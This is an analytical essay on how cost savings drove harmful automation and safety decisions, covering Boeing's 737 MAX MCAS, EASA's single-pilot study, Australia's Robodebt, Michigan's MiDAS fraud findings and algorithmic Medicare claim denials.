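Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted to offer airlines an aircraft that 737 pilots could switch to without simulator training. In December 2011 it signed a contract to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this customer alone.

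MCAS threatened the plan because the FAA might have required simulator training for a new flight-control function. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the notes of their meeting, emphasising that it was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing also rejected a proposed cross-check on the aircraft's airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

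In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, expected to take about two hours, for pilots switching from the older 737.

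Some airlines still wanted simulator sessions. In 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 persuaded one of these airlines to do without them, and he later told a colleague how much money such efforts saved Boeing.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the evidence of a financial motive comes largely from Boeing's emails and Southwest's account of the contract. It is less certain that simulator training would have prevented the crashes. The training would have helped most if it had included an MCAS failure, and Boeing could have told pilots about MCAS without putting them in a simulator.

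The savings from MCAS came from not preparing pilots to supervise it, not from replacing staff. A company saves money in a similar way when it uses software without human review.

### Why the MAX kept flying

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the 737 MAX fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its expected 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. That is about one crash every two years. Airlines worldwide have about seven fatal accidents a year, so the fault would have increased the total by about 7%.

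The estimate assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If it had assumed one in ten, the same calculation would have predicted about 150 crashes.

The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying. It had issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a stabiliser that moves by itself, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. It expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019. Its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them to do certain things. Before the second crash, FAA officials had described the first as a "one-off".

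The FAA's estimate may have made a short wait look acceptable. At most 387 aircraft were flying during the 132 days between the two crashes. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over the 4,800 aircraft the FAA expected Boeing to sell, each flying for 30 years, the chance of a crash in those 132 days would have been about 1.5%, or 3% if each aircraft flew for only 15 years. A second crash so soon suggests that the real risk was much higher, probably because far more than one crew in 100 would fail to stop MCAS.

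Every MAX carried the same fault, as every Waymo did after a faulty software release. But a MAX crashed only if its sensor also failed, so the disasters came one at a time, and regulators had a chance to ground the plane after the first. They didn't, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

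### What Boeing saved and who paid

Boeing very probably misjudged its own interests. The crashes cost it billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). The discount for Southwest would have cost Boeing less than $400 million, although simulator training would also have made the aircraft less attractive to other airlines. If a disaster costs a company $4 billion, saving $400 million is worth the risk only if it raises the chance of the disaster by less than ten percentage points.

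Liability theory predicts that the prospect of such losses should have deterred Boeing, but a company can only account for risks its managers know about. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign of MCAS in 2016. He told the committee that he had not known at the time that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Other employees had raised the first two problems. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS. Another asked in 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he didn't think it was.

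Boeing also rewarded employees for the MAX two years before its first crash. It gave Teal stock options after the plane's first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In the same year it gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the training that needed no simulator.

The passengers and crew died, as did an Indonesian diver during the search for the Lion Air wreck. Airlines had to stop flying MAXs they had bought, including 34 at Southwest, and the aircraft was still grounded 18 months after the second crash. Boeing could compensate airlines and bereaved families, but not the people who died. Ben Garfinkel's argument that an unsafe technology deters its own users did not apply here, because neither the passengers nor the pilots knew that MCAS existed.

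### The proposal for one pilot

European rules require two pilots on every passenger jet. Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider two ways of relaxing this requirement. The first would let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of the flight, while the other slept. The second, more ambitious proposal would have a single pilot fly from takeoff to landing.

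The proposal to have a single pilot at the controls during cruise is meant to save money on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage alone for long periods.

EASA commissioned *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The researchers expected the cruise proposal to save airlines little or nothing under current rules. Airlines could benefit financially if regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, but the researchers found no sign that regulators would. Somebody would also have to pay for more automation and training. Flying with one pilot throughout could save more in wages, but the study did not estimate how much.

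The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots, interviewed people in the industry and ran two simulator experiments. Much of their concern was that a lone pilot could fall ill or asleep. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation as reliably as a second pilot. In one of their own experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

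Waking the other pilot may not solve the problem quickly. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, which could impair their decisions in an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before becoming unable to act. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and find the mask in that time.

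A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulation, the pilot flying chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the error until the second pilot returned. Software could check some routine tasks, but the researchers knew of no system that could replace a colleague's checks in every situation. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because pilots need one after a little more than two hours on average and the trial procedure left one pilot alone for 150 minutes.

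The study concluded in June 2025 that flying with one pilot could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two. This is weaker than a finding that it is more dangerous. The sleep experiment found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, but few pilots took part. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems. Flights with two pilots also don't always have two alert pilots, because current rules allow one to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. Many of the pilots surveyed said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

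Accident records would take a long time to reveal whether one pilot is as safe as two. By the same rule of three used for driverless cars, airlines would have to make about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show that the rate with one pilot was no worse than the present one in 5.6 million. That is more than 40% of all the flights they make in a year, and only a small share of those are long enough for a pilot to sleep. A regulator therefore has to decide mainly from designs, simulations and experience with similar aircraft.

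EASA said it would need more research and new technology before it could recommend flying large airliners with one pilot, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that this effectively halted work on new rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told FLYER that the idea had stalled for now.

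### Why regulators blocked one change and missed the other

The European Union also let the MAX fly until after the second crash, so it was not simply more cautious than the United States. The two proposals reached regulators differently. Manufacturers needed a rule change to remove a pilot, so they had to ask openly, and pilots had a chance to object. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, on the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Closer scrutiny would have followed if Boeing or the FAA had classified MCAS as critical to safety, but neither did. Pilots did not know about the system, so they could not object to it.

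The checks on the MAX were also less independent than those on the single-pilot proposal. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do part of its certification work while Boeing pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure". At least four of the employees doing the FAA's work knew about the test pilot's slow response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. EASA, by contrast, had outside researchers assess single-pilot flying.

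Manufacturers left out important information in both cases, but the omissions had opposite effects. The FAA approved the MAX without knowing how powerful MCAS had become. Rutten and colleagues did not assume that systems would work if manufacturers had not described them well enough to assess. The manufacturers had to show that a lone pilot would be as safe as two. Boeing's own test pilot could not cope with an MCAS failure, and Boeing would have had to explain why if the FAA had required similar proof that pilots could.

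Stricter enforcement of the existing rules might not have been enough. In February 2019, between the two crashes, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations on MCAS.

EASA's decision is only limited evidence that regulators can resist pressure to save money. Under current working-time rules, airlines had little to gain from letting one pilot sleep during the cruise. Boeing, by contrast, could have lost nearly $400 million on a single contract if the FAA had required simulator training. A convincing plan to remove one pilot from every flight would offer airlines much larger savings, so EASA would probably face more pressure to accept it.

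## Automated debt notices in Australia and Michigan

A government that automates its own welfare decisions often writes the rules, runs the software and collects the money itself, whereas Boeing needed a regulator's approval for the 737 MAX. Australia did this between 2015 and 2019 with Robodebt, a scheme that billed people for supposed welfare overpayments. The software followed simple fixed rules and was not AI.

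In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" (overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

### How averaging created false debts

Benefits for jobless people and students in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office usually has only a yearly total from each employer. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared this total with the earnings a recipient had reported. If the two differed, DHS used software to ask the recipient to explain the difference online.

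When people did not reply, or simply confirmed that the yearly total was right, the software spread the total evenly over the period of employment the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Whenever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the software recorded a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $150. (These rates are invented, and all Australian amounts are in Australian dollars.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing.

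| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she is entitled to | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $425 |

The supposed overpayment comes to $5,525 over 13 fortnights, or about $6,078 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income for the months when she was working, but this doesn't help her because she claimed no benefit then.

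Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on the benefit all year who earns $300 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $75 of the benefit every second fortnight. Their average of $150 a fortnight would not reduce it at all. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay, and in 2014 about 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

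The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, found a case much like the invented one. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes a Ms H, who left a job in November 2010 and then claimed unemployment benefit. Tax office records showed her working there all year, so the software averaged her pay over the year and billed her $5,874.53. She asked for a reassessment, but an employee wrongly confirmed the debt and a debt collector demanded immediate payment. DHS eventually reduced the debt to zero.

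In six of Glenn's cases, including this one, reassessment cut the total debt from $20,597 to $1,717. People with correct bills had less reason to complain, so these cases do not measure how often the software was wrong.

### What staff had done before

DHS had been comparing its records with the tax office's since 2004. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed most likely to involve a debt. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get pay records from the employer. DHS did not investigate the rest because checking them by hand cost too much.

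| | Staff investigations | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | about 20,000 | about 783,000 (planned for 2016–17) |
| Who had to find missing pay records | DHS | the recipient |
| Use of averaging | last resort | automatic if records were missing |
| People contacted who turned out to have no debt | 17% to 26% | about 20% |

After the full launch in September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its staff had investigated in a year.

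Critics called the 20% in the last row an error rate. Glenn rejected this because these people had only been asked to explain a discrepancy, and he took some comfort from the figure being the same as before Robodebt. But the remaining 80% were not comparable with the earlier 80%. Staff had usually based debts on actual pay records, whereas by January 2017 the online system had used averaging for 76% of the people who went through it. Staff had also picked the cases most likely to involve a debt. Robodebt worked through the rest, so a careful check should have cleared more than 20% of people. Robodebt cleared only 20%, which suggests that DHS billed many people whom its staff would have cleared.

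DHS had some early evidence of this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a November 2014 test in which averaging produced a debt in 94% of past cases. In the older investigations, staff had chosen the most suspicious cases, yet found debts in roughly 75% to 83% of them. Glenn asked DHS how many debts were likely to be too high, but DHS had never tried to estimate this.

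Nobody has since worked out the true error rate. Averaging was unlawful, so the government later refunded debts that relied on it whether or not the person had been overpaid, and some people probably had been.

It is also debatable how much of the harm software caused. For a year before the online system opened, DHS staff applied the averaging rule by hand to about 100,000 cases. They no longer asked employers for records, so they would have made the same mistake as the software in a case like Ms H's. The decision to stop collecting evidence caused the false debts, and automation made it possible to issue hundreds of thousands of them. Automation also removed the conversation with an officer in which a recipient might have explained that a job had ended in November.

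### The savings and the cost

The Australian government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from Robodebt. One forecast was for gross savings of $1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about $1,270 per review.

That forecast was based on the assumption that the unexamined discrepancies were uncollected debt. But staff had already investigated the 20,000 most promising ones each year, and the Royal Commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money. The online system also worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries.

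The scheme saved the government about $406 million but cost about $971 million to run, suspend and undo, a net loss of $565 million. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, read out these figures from the Royal Commission's final accounts at a press conference (*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

Albanese said the scheme had raised $1.76 billion in debts against about 526,000 people. A Senate committee had earlier counted about 433,000, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people who had paid, an average of nearly $2,000 each.

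Recipients also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. It agreed to pay $112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. More than half of those compensated received less than $300 each, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, which would bring its net loss to more than $1 billion.

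According to the BBC's *Robodebt*, the Royal Commission found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme and was "confident" that there had been others. Two of the dead were aged 22 and 28, and their mothers gave evidence.

Claims on social media that Robodebt killed more than 2,000 people are unsupported. McCutchan, in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, traced the number to 2,030 people who died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a letter. No record shows that the letters caused those deaths, and among hundreds of thousands of recipients, many would have died in that time anyway. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, reports that the deaths officials knew of may have led to reviews of individual cases, but never to a review of the scheme itself.

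### Five years of legal warnings

In November 2014, before the scheme existed, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that nobody could defend such debts in a tribunal or court. The department's lawyers reached a similar but more cautious view in December. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that nobody told DHS about this advice before Christmas. Meanwhile, a DHS employee had read the same law and concluded that it allowed averaging.

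By February 2015 DHS knew of the objection, and it told ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet a few weeks later said no legal change was needed and did not mention averaging. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS official, had intentionally misled the other department while the two were preparing the proposal.

Glenn opened his investigation after newspapers published many stories of false debts around Christmas 2016. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled his office. Glenn reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

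Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected those people's debts but continued to average other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, and the Department of Social Services did not have the advice finalised.

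Two recipients took the government to court in 2019. In the first case, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who confirmed in September that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

The anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but the other four had not. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because much of its evidence would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

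### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia and let software accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system decided many fraud cases, some dating back to 2007, without human involvement, according to Government Technology.

When the agency first rechecked some of these findings, it reversed 93% of them, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. That review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency's final review was more complete and separated the cases that an investigator had worked on. The results are in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

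| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the agency had reversed only 44% of the findings that software made alone, about 16,500 fewer would have been wrong. The 44% rate is the closest thing to a human baseline in either scheme, but the software opened the investigators' cases too, so investigators may have trusted its results. The cases it passed on to them may also have differed from those it decided alone. The table covers only people whom the agency accused, so it doesn't show how much fraud either method missed. Even so, a 44% error rate is poor for accusations of fraud, and the software's was higher.

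Most of the people the agency cleared had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat, so the software's error was often in calling the overpayment fraud, which carried a penalty. In other cases it made nearly the same mistake as Robodebt. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people had not earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits.

In May 2017 the agency reported that it owed refunds in only 13% of the cases it had reversed. In the others, it often owed nothing because it had never collected the penalty (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

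Michigan also allows a rare comparison between fraud findings that people appealed and those they did not. A state audit found that only 8% of appealed findings were upheld, which Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes as a 92% error rate. That figure could have been misleading, because only about 7% of the cases in the final review period had gone through an appeal. But the 85% reversal rate for software-only findings comes entirely from cases without an appeal, so in Michigan the people who did not appeal had been wrongly accused almost as often as those who did.

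Michigan ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had accused. It has since chosen the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Why the harm did not stop them

A welfare agency that bills someone by mistake may collect the money, whereas a hospital earns nothing by missing a tumour. The adoption condition described earlier includes only the savings in running costs. In Australia and Michigan, the errors also brought in revenue, which the agencies lost only if recipients managed to prove the debts wrong.

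Few recipients could do that. Robodebt went back about five years, but DHS's own website told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. DHS left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the amount. In Michigan, the agency failed to notify many of the accused properly, so they missed the deadline to appeal.

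The schemes also looked successful because few people appealed or complained. In DHS's 2015 trial only about 2% of people appealed, which the department recorded as below the normal rate. By early 2017 complaints to DHS equalled less than 1% of the letters it had sent. But anyone who did not respond received a debt based on averaging, and DHS could count that debt towards its savings before anyone checked it.

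On 12 November 2014, Withnell wrote that savings over four years "will likely approach $1b". This was five weeks before the legal advice on whether the department could collect these debts.

Savings were not the only motive. Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the proposal, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission blamed politicians of both main parties for portraying welfare recipients as a burden on taxpayers. Michigan had tightened its eligibility rules two years before it introduced MiDAS. Bridge Michigan reports that the share of the state's jobless residents who qualified for benefits then fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, though the new rules, rather than MiDAS, could explain much of that fall.

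Robodebt also cost the government more than it saved, so the government, like Boeing, misjudged its own interests. The prospect of savings was enough to persuade it to adopt the scheme, and it paid the refunds and compensation years later, mostly after the ministers who launched the scheme had moved to other posts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind forecasts like this one and give them to the finance department to test, and that the government consider setting up a body to audit automated decisions. An auditor could have learned a lot from DHS's 2015 trial, in which only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter. Most of the others were bound to be billed on averaged income, but DHS launched the online system without properly evaluating the trial.

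## Algorithms that decide on health cover in the United States

A health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment keeps the money unless the patient challenges the decision, much as welfare agencies kept debts that nobody contested. The best-known dispute over software that helps insurers deny claims involves Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are over 65 or have disabilities. About half of its 67 million members have chosen a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private company runs. The government pays that company a fixed monthly amount, however much care its members use, according to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group.

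Medicare Advantage companies control spending partly through *prior authorisation*, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. They made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation. Care after a hospital stay is an obvious place to save. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, the average stay costs $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility and $24,000 in a rehabilitation hospital.

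### How nH Predict works

nH Predict is a program that estimates how much of this care a patient will need. Its developer, naviHealth, manages care after hospital for insurers, and UnitedHealth Group, the largest American insurer, bought the company in 2020. In 2023 patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth over the program, in a case called Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

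Such an estimate can be a useful guide but a bad limit on how long an insurer pays for care. If similar patients stayed 20 days on average, but some needed 10 and others 35, an insurer that stops paying at 20 days will cut off patients who recover slowly while they still need care.

The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth did roughly this by setting a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplining or firing employees who deviated. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients, staff would have had more freedom, because a short stay could offset a long one. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* traces the 1% figure to internal documents described by the health news site STAT, and reports the company's reply that it uses the tool only as "a guide". UnitedHealth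 Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the plaintiffs' account of the tool, the target and the discipline.

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, and his appeals failed. His family says they then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

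The court has dismissed most of the original claims, but it is still considering whether UnitedHealth broke its insurance contracts. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions. In the same order, the judge refused the plaintiffs' requests for data on the program's financial benefits and on employee incentives, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). The lawsuit may therefore reveal much more about the software than about whether money drove its use.

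In September the judge let UnitedHealth add a defence based on a rule against using lawsuits to challenge prices that regulators have approved. The judge gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). The court had not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent other patients. Georgetown Law's list of 49 major filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no trial or settlement.

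### Reversal rate and error rate

In their complaint, the plaintiffs say nH Predict has "a 90% error rate", a figure that has since spread widely. They base it on their belief that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

As in the earlier example of an agency's notices, these figures leave the error rate almost completely open. Patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180, so even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of their appeals, the wrongful share lies between

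a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The 0.2% figure also doesn't apply to these patients, because it comes from a study of plans that people buy under the Affordable Care Act, a separate market. Medicare Advantage members appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The federal health department's inspector general found that, for June 2024, patients of 19 insurers appealed 18% of refused requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and won 95% of those appeals (HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026)).

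| | Appealed | Reversed | Possible share of refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage refusals, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% to 97.6% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |

More appeals raise the bottom of the range but hardly change the top. Even the last row covers only refusals, and the insurers must also have approved some stays that patients did not need. The insurers refused 12% of nursing-facility requests, so wrongful refusals made up between 2% and 12% of their decisions on these requests.

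The share of denials that were wrong depends on the people who did not appeal. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would put that share well below the reversal rate. But someone recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal even with a strong case. In Michigan, the people who never appealed had been wrongly accused of fraud almost as often as those who did.

A reversal may not mean that the insurer made a mistake. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there would hurt the plan's official quality rating. When few members appeal, the insurer may do better to give in. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility refusals that its members appealed, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A rate that high looks more like a policy of not contesting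 appeals than a judgment on each case, though it also suggests that the company saw little point in defending its refusals.

The plaintiffs' histories don't fit the 90% figure either. Glennette Kell won an appeal to an outside reviewer and then lost the next one two weeks later, while Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost every such appeal that the complaint describes. These cases aren't evidence of a low error rate, because patients who win their appeals have less reason to sue.

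### What a sample of refusals found

Checking a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed them, avoids the problem. The inspector general did this in a 2022 report on refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coding experts reviewed the files and found that 13% of the refused prior-authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

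That rate is far below 90%, but if it also applied in 2023, about 416,000 of the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage plans refused that year were wrongly refused.

The 13% figure is the closest thing here to a human baseline, although some insurers were already using software in 2019. It also covers every kind of treatment, and refusals of care after a hospital stay may be wrong more often. For nursing-facility admissions, appeals alone overturned 17% of refusals in June 2024.

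The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. If every additional refusal was wrong, wrongful refusals made up at least half of the 2022 total, but the additional refusals could all have been right if earlier reviewers had been approving stays that patients did not need. Automation also may not explain the whole increase, because insurers relaxed some of their checks early in the pandemic, which made 2020 an unusually low starting point.

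According to the inspector's 2026 figures, naviHealth handled half of all nursing-facility requests in one month and refused 14% of them, while insurers that did the work themselves refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%. Patients who appealed naviHealth's refusals won 97% of the time. These figures fit the allegation that naviHealth refuses too readily, but they are weak evidence about nH Predict, which the inspector's summary does not mention. Other contractors may use software too, and the insurers that hire naviHealth may have different patients.

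The inspector could not tell from these data which refusals were appropriate, and plans to examine a sample of case files, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, replied that the reports do not account for how widely the cost and quality of such care vary (Connole).

The financial incentive is easier to establish than the error rate. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 nursing-facility stays that would have cost it $16,000 each. If patients appeal 18 of the refusals and win 17, the insurer avoids paying for 83 stays and saves about $1.3 million, less whatever it spends on cheaper care at home. The wages of the staff who would otherwise have reviewed the requests are small by comparison. Unlike a hospital that saves on labour by buying an AI mammogram reader, an insurer saves mainly on treatment,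 and would do so with human reviewers too. Software lets it produce refusals cheaply and gives managers a number to hold their staff to.

### Medicare's WISeR experiment

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, with fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023 compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

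The trial applies to more than a dozen treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds, implants that stimulate nerves, and keyhole surgery on arthritic knees. Medicare's coverage rules have not changed. DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains that a doctor can ask for approval beforehand or treat the patient first and submit to a review before payment. Doctors who treat first risk not being paid for the work.

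Six technology companies run the reviews, using AI to compare the patient's documents with Medicare's rules. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. A human clinician must review every refusal, but the clinician knows that the software did not approve the request, and critics fear that automation bias will lead busy reviewers to defer to the software.

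The contractors' pay is the most disputed part of the design. The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, written by health economists, explains that each company receives a percentage of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments it refuses. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, adds that a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

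This penalty only weakly discourages wrongful refusals. Suppose the contractor's share is 10% and a treatment costs $2,000, so each refusal earns it $200. If patients appeal 18% of wrongful refusals, as they did with nursing facilities, and always win, a wrongful refusal still earns the contractor $164 on average. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, CMS would have to take back the $200 and charge about another $911 for each reversal. CMS can also discipline a contractor whose refusals look wrong, and that threat probably matters more to the companies than losing individual fees.

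### The first year

CMS needed that power almost immediately. According to Hanson, it wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusals. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the foundation's first batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and refusals and includes reports of harm to patients. The foundation opposes the programme, and records of complaints cannot show how common the problems were.

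HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* collects press reports from the six states. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that decisions took two weeks, although the programme's target is 72 hours. A patient in Washington waited more than two months for a treatment that let him walk without pain. In Texas, officials estimated that contractors approved 62% of requests at the first attempt. Medicare Advantage insurers refuse fewer than 8% of requests overall, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the Texas requests that weren't approved may only have been missing a document.

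Doctors in Arizona reported spending more than an hour on the phone to arrange a conversation about a refusal, then waiting weeks for it. Such obstacles also protect the contractors' income, because a contractor keeps its fee whenever a doctor gives up before appealing.

Politicians had objected before the trial began. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to block its funding, but CMS went ahead.

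### Does WISeR cut waste?

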